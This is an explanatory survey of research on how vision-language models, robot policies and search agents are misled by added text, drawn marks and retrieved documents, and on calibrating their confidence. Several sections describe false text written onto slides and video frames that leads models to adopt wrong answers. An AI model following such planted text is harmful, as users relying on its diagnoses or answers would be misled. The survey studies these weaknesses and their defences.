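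Testers can look for a learned shortcut by adding a meaningless mark to images, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the model's scores shift in one direction. If they have the training data, they can also check whether the mark appears more often with one diagnosis than another. Retraining on images where pen marks are equally common around harmless and dangerous moles should weaken the shortcut.

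These checks could easily miss a model that accepts written claims as true. A meaningless scribble contains no claim to accept, and counting marks in the training data would not show how the model will respond to a new sentence. Testers need to change the meaning of the text while keeping its size, position and style the same, then compare the model's answers on true, false and irrelevant versions with its answer on a clean image. If the answers follow the false text, one remedy, which Clusmann and colleagues suggest, is to hide the text before the model sees the image. This is simple when the note is in the margin but harder when it crosses the tissue, and it also hides useful notes.

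### Newer models and written text

The slide study tested models from 2024, and developers have since released several newer generations. Later studies of added text used videos and diagrams instead of pathology slides, so they can show whether the general weakness remains but not how a current model would read a slide.

*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 6,057 video samples with multiple-choice questions. Some videos had no added text, some had a true statement written on every frame, and some had a false statement that supported a wrong answer. For example, a video of someone securing wooden beams might carry text saying that a person is cutting metal. The table gives the main results for the strongest commercial model in the study and a mid-sized open one, with the adoption rate in the last column.

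| Video collection | Model | Points of accuracy lost to false text | Accuracy with false text | Answers that matched the false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 72.8% | 7.4% |
| LLaVA-Video | Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.2 | 27.6% | 71.4% |
| VideoMME | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 60.1% | 13.5% |
| VideoMME | Qwen3-VL-30B | 13.8 | 34.7% | 58.7% |
| TemporalBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.2 | 61.9% | 38.0% |
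| TemporalBench | Qwen3-VL-30B | 43.6 | 15.7% | 80.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro generally resisted false text far better than Qwen3-VL-30B, but on TemporalBench, which asks about fine details of how events unfold, it gave the false text's answer more than a third of the time. The size of its losses is also uncertain, because the study's main results show a drop of 0.7 points on VideoMME while an appendix shows a drop of 15.3 points, from 74.1% to 58.8%. The appendix still shows larger losses for the Qwen models, so the finding that Gemini lost less than they did is more reliable than any single figure for Gemini.

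False text also strengthened existing errors. When a model was already wrong without any text, adding false text raised the probability it assigned to the answer in that text.

Asking the smallest Qwen model to reason step by step raised its accuracy with false text on LLaVA-Video only from 27.8% to 29.5%. Qi and colleagues also modified the model, giving it one component for on-screen text and another for the scene, and trained it on examples where the two conflicted. Its accuracy with false text rose to 77.1% on LLaVA-Video, and it also improved on the other two collections. So training can at least partly correct the weakness.

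Accurate text can also cause errors. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, added correct but irrelevant information to 506 images, mostly from mathematics and reasoning tests. Human reviewers checked that the right answer stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 69.2% and GPT-5's from 81.6% to 78.1%. These losses are much smaller than those in the slide study, perhaps because the additions did not state an answer. They are also net losses, so if the additions led the models to correct some wrong answers, they made more right answers wrong than the totals show.

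The reasoning versions of the models lost more than the originals. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 points, while five versions of it with extra training in long reasoning lost between 8.1 and 12.8. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0. When the researchers degraded the same images with blur, noise and similar effects, the reasoning models held up about as well as the originals. This suggests that the reasoning models processed the images just as well but were more likely to use the irrelevant addition.

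The models' written answers fit that explanation. The added information came up in 53.4% of GPT-5's wrong answers but only 9.1% of its right ones. This doesn't prove that the addition caused the errors, because a model's answers to hard questions may mention more of the input in general.

Accurate marks can help a model. In *When Prompts Mislead* (2026), a study of retinal photographs, outlining the actual abnormality raised a model's accuracy from 58% with no help to 75%. But when the researchers kept the correct outline and added a description to the instructions that contradicted the image, accuracy fell to 46%. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that text dominated models' decisions even when the image contained the evidence they needed. Hiding the writing on an image will therefore not protect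 a model that receives the same false statement in its instructions or in the patient's notes.

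## Coloured masks and drawn paths on a robot's camera image

Some robot engineers deliberately train a robot to act on marks, much as the skin-cancer classifier accidentally learned to respond to ink. They draw the marks on the robot's camera images during training, so that the robot has less to work out from the raw picture.

A policy is the program that turns a robot's camera images and joint positions into movements. Engineers often train one by imitation. A person steers the arm through a task many times, and the policy learns to reproduce those movements from the images. But it may also come to rely on anything in the images that goes along with the right movement, including the floor and the furniture. In *SEVO*, Fang, Zhuang and Miao (2026) trained two standard policies to pick up a water bottle. The policies succeeded in 75% and 70% of attempts in the training room, but only 30% and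 35% in other rooms with similar floors. Painting the bottle a fixed colour in the image gives the policy something that changes less from room to room.

Marks can also show what is hard to describe in words. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes a written instruction as well as images, and it may struggle to find "line 2, column 4" of an egg carton. In *VP-VLA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use one model to split the instruction into steps and name the object and destination for each. Software then draws a crosshair on the object and a box around the destination. Across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 48.8% without marks to 53.8% with them. In the egg-carton test on a real robot, a person drew the box by hand. With partial credit for near misses, the robot scored 91%, compared with 71% for a policy that had only the words.

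In *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors*, Staley, Pyles and colleagues (2026) coloured the target object green and its destination blue in the camera image, and shortened the instruction to "Pick the object and place it." Success rose from 27% with a full description to 31% with the colours, and from 11% to 20% in cluttered scenes. The masks came from the simulator, which records where every object is, and the researchers left the effect of a fallible detector to future work. That effect could be large because only the green mask identifies the target. If the mask covers the wrong object, the robot can't use the instruction to detect the error.

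Drawn paths give a policy a record of recent movement. In *TraceVLA*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2024) traced how points in the scene had moved over the last few frames and drew the traces on the image. The policy's success rate in simulation was 47.7%, compared with 40.2% for the model they started from. They also gave the policy a clean copy of the image, because a line might hide the gripper or the object. In training they left out the traces at random, so that the policy would still work if the tracking program failed. These precautions are sensible, but they don't protect against a wrong path.

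### How SEVO makes yellow a signal to move

Fang and colleagues chose transparent bottles because they blend into whatever is behind them. A detector outlines the bottle in each frame, and software blends yellow into the outlined area at 45% opacity:

*new value = (1 − 0.45 × M) × old value + 0.45 × M × yellow value*

M is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside it. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and yellow is (255, 255, 0). Suppose a dark brown floor shows through the bottle, and one pixel there is (60, 50, 40). Its new red value is 0.55 × 60 + 0.45 × 255, or about 148. Green becomes 142 and blue becomes 22, so the pixel turns a dull yellow. A pixel of the same floor outside the outline stays at (60, 50, 40).

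A near-white pixel of (240, 240, 240) becomes (247, 247, 132), a much paler yellow. The overlay therefore shrinks the differences between backgrounds to 55% of their original size but doesn't remove them. The remaining differences may have contributed to the system's failure on a white laboratory floor, where the two policies succeeded in 10% and 5% of attempts. Fang and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of bright floors in the training recordings, and a policy they trained in that laboratory worked there.

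The formula also discards the detector's confidence. M can only be 0 or 1, so an uncertain detection produces the same yellow as a certain one.

During training, the operators waited for yellow to appear and started to move the arm about a second later. They also recorded scenes with no bottle, in which the arm stayed still. The policy could therefore learn yellow as its signal to act. Fang and colleagues describe this as a safety gate, because the arm should move only when the detector has found a bottle.

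The full system also includes a red light and training recordings with varied backgrounds. The researchers ran 100 attempts with each combination below. They used ACT, a small policy whose parts are all trainable, and SmolVLA, a larger policy whose vision component stays fixed during training.

| Yellow overlay | Red light | Varied backgrounds | ACT | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% | 79% |
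| No | Yes | Yes | 87% | 76% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 84% | 71% |
| Yes | No | No | 75% | 61% |
| No | Yes | No | 66% | 53% |
| No | No | No | 63% | 51% |

In the full system, the overlay added only 3 points for each policy, which could easily be chance with 100 attempts per combination. It seems to matter more without the other measures, as it raised success from 63% to 75% and from 51% to 61% when used alone. The 63% is a little doubtful because it is supposed to combine results from the training room and similar new rooms, but the separate figures for those, 75% and 30%, average 52.5%.

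Fang and colleagues report that the arm never moved in empty scenes with any version of the system. Because every version behaved this way and the training recordings included empty scenes, the result doesn't show that the overlay prevents false starts. A more specific benefit of the overlay is that it helped the arm avoid other shiny objects, which policies without it also grasped, although the paper doesn't say how often.

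The robot also picked up highlighted bottles of brands and shapes not seen in training. Fang and colleagues conclude that the policy relies on the yellow mask rather than a particular bottle's appearance. This is plausible, but the policy may instead have simply repeated a motion from training. In the training recordings, the bottle stood in nearly the same place every time, and the operators used the same grasping motion. Repeating that motion would also pick up an unfamiliar bottle in the usual spot.

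Even an accurate mask can hide something the policy needs. When the researchers added a camera at the robot's wrist, the yellow overlay filled its view as the gripper approached the bottle, hiding cues about distance. The overlay still raised ACT's success in this set-up from 76% to 86% when the training backgrounds were varied. When they were not varied and the red light was on, success was 35% without the overlay and 22% with it. The overlay may have done harm here despite being correct, but this is one comparison among several, so the result may be a fluke.

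### What a wrong or missing mask might do

Fang and colleagues did not test a wrong or missing mask, so the predictions here are inferences from how they trained the policy.

If the detector misses a bottle, the arm will probably make an error of omission and stay still, because the operators never started a movement without yellow in view. The 87% success rate without the overlay doesn't contradict this prediction. SEVO processes images the same way in training and in use, so that figure presumably comes from a policy that never learned to depend on yellow. A policy trained with yellow and then run without it might do much worse.

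A robot with a learned aid has two unaided baselines. One is a policy trained without the aid, which is useful for deciding whether to build the aid. The other is the policy trained with the aid but run with it switched off, and only this baseline shows what happens when the detector fails during deployment.

If the detector paints a glass vase yellow, the arm will probably start to move. A policy that follows the mask would reach for the vase, while one that mostly repeats a learned motion would close its gripper where the bottle usually stands. Both would be errors of commission. Testers could tell the two errors apart by putting a bottle and a vase side by side, painting only the vase, and then swapping the objects' positions.

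The crosshairs in VP-VLA could cause a more persistent error. In the main version of the system, the planning model updates the target only when the gripper opens or closes. If it names the wrong object, the crosshair would presumably stay on that object until the gripper closed on something. The software also keeps only the best match for the named object, so a match that barely passes the threshold gets the same crosshair as an excellent one.

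### Experiments that disturbed the aid

In *GuidedAttention*, Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to an aid for a robot policy. The policy uses keypoints, which are positions in the image that matter for the task, such as the bottom of a ring and the base of the pole it has to go over. The policy predicts the keypoints itself, but a person can correct them by clicking on the first frame, and a tracking program then follows them through later frames. The policy receives the corrected positions as data rather than as marks on the image.

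The researchers tested the ring task in simulation, with object positions and a table texture that were absent from training. With accurate clicks, the policy succeeded in 83.3% of attempts. Adding random errors of 8 pixels to the person's clicks, on an image 320 pixels wide, lowered the success rate by about 20 points. Errors of the same size in the tracker's output lowered it by about 30 points, even though that policy had also trained with them. In both cases, the policy still did far better than policies without keypoints.

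Another experiment in the paper, designed to show the value of human correction, comes closer to showing the effect of a badly misplaced mark. A real robot had to fold a towel on a table strewn with colourful blocks. The blocks led the policy to put its keypoints in the wrong place, and the robot missed the corner of the towel. Correcting the keypoints raised success by roughly 80 points, to about 40 points above an ordinary policy that used no keypoints. The policy with uncorrected keypoints therefore did about 40 points worse than the ordinary policy.

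The simulated tasks showed the same effect more weakly. When only the table texture changed, the policy succeeded in 45.6% of attempts with its own keypoints, compared with 54.4% for the ordinary policy and 76.7% with corrected keypoints. But a variant that used the keypoints' coordinates directly reached 70.0% without correction, so poor keypoints don't fully explain the result. The keypoints were also the policy's own predictions, whereas a mask comes from a separate detector. Still, the towel result is the best evidence in these studies that a misplaced mark can be worse than no mark.

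Murooka and colleagues also compared their method with coloured markers drawn on the image at the same positions. The markers were always correctly placed and only the scene changed, so the comparison shows how well policies use correct marks. Each figure comes from 30 attempts at the ring task.

| Aid | Familiar scene | New positions and table texture |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected keypoints, supplied as data | 86.7% | 83.3% |
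| Boxes drawn on the image | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| Dots drawn on the image | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| None | 56.7% | 10.0% |

The dots did no better than having no aid. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues replaced their crosshair with a dot, the success rate was 47.3%, slightly below the 48.8% without marks. Their crosshairs and boxes also helped much less without an extra training exercise in which the model had to state the marks' coordinates. So a correct mark may have little effect on a policy that hasn't been trained to interpret it.

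This makes any test of a wrong mark harder to interpret, because a policy that hardly uses its marks will seem robust when someone corrupts them.

The disturbance test in *μ0* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) may have this problem. Their model forecasts the 3D paths of points on objects, tools and hands, and a policy receives information about these paths as data. When the researchers added random noise to the forecasts, average success on eight simulated kitchen tasks fell from 30.25% to 27.5%. With 50 attempts per task, that is a drop from 121 to 110 successes out of 400, which could be due to chance.

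The same design with no forecast paths succeeded in 28.25% of attempts, or 113 out of 400. The paths had therefore added only eight successes, so little benefit could be lost by making them worse. A version with a smaller control network depended on the paths much more, succeeding in 25.6% of attempts with them and 10.6% without. Adding noise to that version's paths would have been a harder test.

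### Why random noise is a mild test

Small random errors leave a mark close to the right object. If they are independent from one frame to the next, averaging over *n* frames also divides the typical error by the square root of *n*, so an error of 8 pixels shrinks to 2 pixels over 16 frames. But if the detector keeps marking the wrong cup, 60 pixels from the right one, the average is still 60 pixels off after any number of frames. Averaging doesn't reduce an error in a person's first click either, because the tracker carries it forward, but a click that is 8 pixels off still lands near the pole.

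A policy could learn to give less weight to a mark that jitters, because the jitter is visible, but a steady mark on the wrong object looks the same as a correct one.

Noise and wrong marks also cause different failures. Noise may make a robot fumble the right cup, while a mark on the wrong cup may make it pick up that cup perfectly. A success rate counts both as failures, so testers need to record which object the robot reached for to tell them apart. They can also use that record to calculate the adoption and override rates for the wrong mark.

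### Checking a detector's output before the robot acts

If a policy can't judge its own marks, a second model might check them first. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a simulated household robot in *Tools Fail*. In their example, a detector labels a tomato as an apple, and the robot's planner acts on the label without any error message appearing. The harm depends on the task, since mislabelling a loaf of bread doesn't matter if the robot doesn't need the bread.

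The tomato is only an illustration. The experiment measured whether models could spot faulty outputs. The researchers collected 490 actions the planner suggested and 214 outputs from the detector. They showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the robot's view, its task and the suggested action or list of objects. The models had to reject actions that would fail and detections that were wrong about objects the task required.

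Sun and colleagues scored the answers with F1, a measure that falls with both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 when there are neither. With basic instructions, GPT-4o scored 43 and Gemini 49 on the planner's actions. Their scores rose to 60 and 65 when the instructions listed common failures and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their best scores on the detector's outputs were 69 and 67.

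Adding the tool's confidence score mostly didn't help, and GPT-4o did slightly worse with it in every comparison. For the planner, this score was the success rate of the robot's last five actions, which is a poor guide to whether the next will succeed.

The models also rejected many acceptable outputs, and they were least accurate when the detector made no mistakes. A robot that consulted such a checker before every action would often stop unnecessarily. The models became more accurate as the number of mistakes grew, which suggests that a single wrong label in an otherwise correct list, like the tomato, would be among the hardest to catch. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. The experiment ended with the decision to accept or reject, so it doesn't show how often a wrong label would have made the robot fail its task.

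### Useful and irrelevant signs

Robots also see text that other people have put in the scene. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that passes a sign reading "TURN RIGHT". If a roadblock lies ahead, the vehicle should follow the sign even though its user asked for a different route. If the sign is for parking unrelated to the journey, following it takes the vehicle off course.

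The words on the sign are the same in both scenes and not false in either, but they apply to the vehicle in only one. The tests for labels on medical images compare true and false versions of a text, so they would miss this kind of error. To find it, testers would need to keep the sign the same and change the scene around it.

Chang and colleagues tested seven vision-language models as planners for household robots and image editors. Most of the models detected more than 80% of the text the researchers added to images, but what they read often had no effect on their plans. GPT-5 read text well but tended to leave it out of its plans, even when it was useful, as a notice that a microwave is out of use would be. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted on text more often, but they also acted on more of the text that led them away from the user's task. The study mainly compared helpful text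 with deliberately misleading text, so it doesn't show how often a model follows a sign that is merely irrelevant.

The models did better when the researchers divided the work. One model reported the text in the scene, a second decided whether to follow it, and a third made the plan. With GPT-5, the success rate for useful text rose from 3.7% to 97.0%, while the rate for misleading text stayed at zero. Among the models that had mostly ignored useful text, DeepSeek-VL improved the least, from 3.0% to 38.0%. GPT-5 could evidently judge whether a sign mattered when that was a separate job, but it rarely used that judgement when it had to read, decide and plan at once.

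## Search results that raise confidence without settling the question

Accurate search results can mislead a language model, just as an accurate but irrelevant sign can mislead a robot. Suppose someone asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. The search returns a page explaining that the error appears when an address contains a typo or a page has moved. The page is accurate and on topic, but it doesn't name a laboratory. A model that doesn't know the answer should say so, but models often guess instead.

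### Whether the documents contain the answer

Rashtchian and Juan (2025) use this example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* to explain "sufficient context", an idea they developed with Joren, Zhang and colleagues in *Sufficient Context* (2024). Documents are sufficient if someone could use the information in them to give a plausible, definite answer to the question, and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The definition doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a page tracing the error to room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, would be sufficient even if the story were false.

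The reader may combine several facts but may not assume missing ones. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

A developer can use this test on live questions because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. People labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels. The researchers then ran the model on larger sets of questions. It labelled the documents sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, where people had chosen the supporting pages, but for only 44.6% in Musique, where each answer requires several facts.

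The table shows how five models from 2024 answered the hand-labelled examples, 63 with sufficient documents and 52 without.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: refused | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: refused | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
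| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong on 2 of the 63 questions with sufficient documents and 19 of the 52 with insufficient documents. The table doesn't include the model's results without any documents, so we can't tell from it how many of those 19 errors the documents caused.

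Models also refuse less often when they have documents. Claude's refusals fell from 84.1% to 52.0%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Fewer refusals are good if the documents supply the answer, but harmful if the model guesses wrong instead of refusing. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient documents, which may be harder.

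Joren and colleagues also tested two small models on the same questions with and without documents. On Musique, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.4% of questions without documents and 53.6% with them. Its right answers rose by 16.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 6.0, so right answers made up most of the drop in refusals. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that often require several facts, Llama's wrong answers fell slightly with documents. Mistral 7B gave fewer wrong answers with documents on both sets.

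### Deciding when to answer

Making a model refuse whenever the documents are insufficient would discard many right answers. On the larger question sets, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient documents. In some cases they had learned the answer in training, guessed correctly on a yes/no question, or found in the documents the one fact they lacked.

Joren and colleagues instead combined two signals: whether the documents were sufficient, and the model's estimate of the probability that its answer was right. They trained a simple statistical model on these signals to predict whether an answer was wrong. The developer then chooses a cut-off, and the system withholds any answer whose predicted risk exceeds it. A medical service might choose a stricter cut-off than a creative-writing tool.

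When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the HotpotQA questions, this method raised the accuracy of its answers by more than 5 points over using the model's confidence alone, which means three or four fewer wrong answers in every 70. Gemma's accuracy rose by more than 10 points at the strictest settings on HotpotQA but did not improve on Musique.

Training models to refuse worked less well. The researchers trained Llama and Mistral on examples in which they had changed a fifth of the answers to "I don't know". Both models then refused less often than before, and Mistral's wrong answers on Musique rose from 59.4% to about 75%. The other four fifths still had answers, which may have taught the models to answer more readily.

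### Greater confidence in existing mistakes

A model that doesn't refuse to answer can still warn the user by stating low confidence. Xuan and colleagues tested how tools affect the confidence stated by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered questions from memory, with a tool, and with the tool after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python code interpreter for mathematics.

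The table shows the model's accuracy and its mean confidence on wrong answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence figures cover only questions that the model got wrong in all three settings.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy: no tool | With tool | After training | Mean confidence on wrong answers: no tool | With tool | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
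| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, accuracy nearly tripled while the model became more confident in its remaining mistakes. With the code interpreter, its confidence in mistakes fell, although accuracy also fell at first.

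Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the agent may treat having searched as a reason to be sure. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because agents could use code only on the mathematics questions and search only on the factual ones.

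Training also accounts for much of the rise. On Natural Questions, confidence rose by 0.022 when the model gained search and by another 0.047 after training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes the usual way of training search agents, which gives a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong guess earns the same reward as admitting that the evidence is insufficient, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to learn when to stop. This reward can't be the whole explanation, since confidence in mistakes fell when the researchers trained the model to use code.

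The experiment used one model with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Its confidence figures also leave out errors caused by search, so they don't show how sure the model was of those wrong answers.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

To correct the overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues changed the reward to depend on both the answer and the agent's stated confidence *q*, written as a number from 0 to 1:

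*reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)*

*reward for a wrong answer = −β₂ × q²*

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence matters. Suppose both are 1 and the agent's answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the agent states 90% confidence, its reward is 1.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of 0.3 × 1.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.03. If it states 30%, its reward is 1.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.39. With equal weights, the agent always gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right.

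The fixed 1 in the first line maintains the agent's incentive to answer correctly. An earlier reward lacked this margin, so at zero confidence a right answer scored no higher than a wrong one. When Xuan and colleagues used that earlier reward on the 3-billion-parameter model, stated confidence became much more accurate, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

They measured expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted answers into bands by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. An error of 0.30 means an average gap of 30 percentage points. These are the results on Natural Questions.

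| Model | Accuracy: usual reward | Accuracy: new reward | Calibration error: usual reward | Calibration error: new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% | 45.5% | 0.528 | 0.303 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% | 69.3% | 0.363 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7% | 45.5% | 0.452 | 0.272 |

Calibration improved for all three models on all three question sets. The two Qwen2.5 models also became more accurate, while Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The smallest model's confidence was still off by an average of 30 points on Natural Questions.

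In *DualStake*, a different team (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same reward to a 7-billion-parameter model and found a larger loss of accuracy. Across eight question sets, accuracy averaged 33.5%, compared with 37.0% after ordinary training. Average calibration error fell from 0.518 to 0.300, but it rose on two of the eight sets. The team started from a version of the model without instruction training, which may explain some of the difference from the original results.

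In the paper's own method, the agent reports its confidence twice, once after the last search and again after the answer. Before any calibration training, the first figure was better calibrated in all four models tested, so developers may get a better estimate by asking before the agent commits to an answer. Training that rewarded accuracy in both figures reduced calibration error to 0.178, with average accuracy at 37.5%.

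Just rescaling the ordinary agent's confidence gave an even lower calibration error of 0.151, but the rescaled confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It scored 0.538 on a measure of this where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.712 for confidence from *DualStake*. An agent that is right 37% of the time could state 37% confidence in every answer and have no calibration error, but users couldn't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

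### Newer search agents

Larger models also tend to become overconfident when they search. *Look It Up* (2025) compared four commercial models with and without web search. Accuracy improved overall, but calibration error rose for every model.

| Model | Calibration error without search | Calibration error with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
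| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The table covers all answers, so it doesn't show whether the models became surer of their old mistakes, of new ones, or of both.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that a more recent model, GPT-5.6-sol, gave 118 of its 123 answers with at least 90% confidence in the version of the test with buried evidence. Its confidence in those 118 answers averaged 98.4%, but only 81.4% were right. They included 22 of its 26 wrong answers, so a rule that sent every answer below 90% confidence to a person would have caught only four errors. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely across confidence levels.

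An agent's stated confidence can help rank its answers even when it is too high. In *BrowseConf* (2025), a study of web agents on hard search problems, the best model was right on only 53.33% of the answers it gave with 90% to 94% confidence. But accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence and more than twice the overall average above 95%. A developer could therefore measure an agent's accuracy at each confidence level, then use its stated confidence to decide which answers to check first.

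Search doesn't always make calibration worse. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, cites earlier work by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions. In its own tests, search helped with forecasts about economics and sport but often had no effect on forecasts about politics, science and technology, or made them worse. Figures are also hard to compare across studies because researchers use different numbers of confidence bands. Xuan and colleagues used ten, while *LoHoSearch* (2026), a test of long searches, uses five.

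### Retrieval in medical question answering

Medical answers often need several facts, so documents can be partly useful and still leave out something essential. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked each step between search and answer. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style questions, with and without 16 retrieved passages. Each question had a list of facts that an adequate answer must include.

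Only 21.8% of the passages supported any of these facts, and for 31% of the questions, no passage did. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's responses that were free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, a drop of 12 responses out of 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Experts agreed only moderately when judging factual accuracy, so Llama's one-point drop means little.

With retrieval, the models also left out some essential facts that they had included without it. When no passage supported an essential fact, Llama's coverage fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. Someone who checked only whether each statement was true would miss these omissions.

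Other errors came from passages that only looked relevant. GPT-4o named 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of that material in its answer.

Kim and colleagues then tested nine models on 2,374 medical exam questions. Retrieval lowered accuracy for six of them. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.1 points, but GPT-5.4, the most accurate without retrieval, fell from 82.5% to 79.9%. On a set of published clinical cases, GPT-5.4 fell from 85.4% to 80.4%. A strong model has already learned much of what is in a medical textbook, so relevant passages help it less, while irrelevant ones can still mislead it.

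The researchers tried two remedies together. They searched with the model's own draft reasoning instead of the original question, and they trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. All nine models did better than with ordinary retrieval, but GPT-5.4 remained 1.0 point below its unaided score on both sets. On the exam questions, that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

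A search that uses a draft answer can also miss evidence for the correct one. In one child's case, the model's draft answer was parvovirus, so the search concentrated on parvovirus and found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, a tick-borne infection called ehrlichiosis.

These tests mostly cover established knowledge, which favours models without retrieval. Documents should be more useful when they contain information the model can't have learned, such as a guideline published after its training or a patient's own records.

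### How models weigh evidence against their own answers

Strong models can lose accuracy, perhaps partly because they give too little weight to what they already know. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve open models problems along with a proposed answer that seemed to come from a tool or a user. The proposed answers were short, unlike search documents, so the results may not carry over exactly to retrieval.

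They describe a model's behaviour with a formula:

*probability of an answer with evidence ∝ (probability without evidence)ʷ × strength of the evidence for that answer*

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and *w* is the weight the model gives to its earlier view. A model that followed the rules of probability would have a *w* of 1. In arithmetic tests on nine models, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65.

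Suppose a model gives the right answer odds of 9 to 1 over a particular wrong one, and then receives evidence that triples the odds of the wrong answer. With a *w* of 1, the right answer is still ahead by 3 to 1. With a *w* of 0.4, the original 9 to 1 shrinks to about 2.4 to 1, and the evidence then puts the wrong answer slightly ahead.

The apparent source also mattered. In all nine models, *w* was lower when the proposed answer came from a tool than when it came from a user. Even within a user's message, "my calculator showed" persuaded the models more often than "I believe the answer is".

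A wrong but nearly correct answer could help or harm a model, depending on how well the model did without it. Such an answer raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on some problems the model almost never solved, but lowered it from 76.3% to 22.4% on some easier ones.

So a source has to be more reliable to help a more capable model. Suppose a model is right 76% of the time without the source, 22% of the time when the source is wrong and 98% of the time when the source is right. The source helps only if it is right more than about 71% of the time, which is (76 − 22) ÷ (98 − 22). A less capable model might benefit from a much worse source. But Kawada and Kellis estimate that, across problems of mixed difficulty, all nine models would do better by always consulting a source that is right 80% of the time than by never consulting it.

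Models were also especially likely to accept the mistakes they tended to make. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.4% for other, similar wrong answers. A search based on a model's first guess, as in the ehrlichiosis case, could therefore return the kind of evidence the model is least likely to reject.

Models often used wrong answers that they could recognize as wrong. On a set of logic puzzles, Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when its only task was to check them. When the same solutions came with the puzzles as suggestions, it adopted all of them. Each of the twelve models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions it had rejected.

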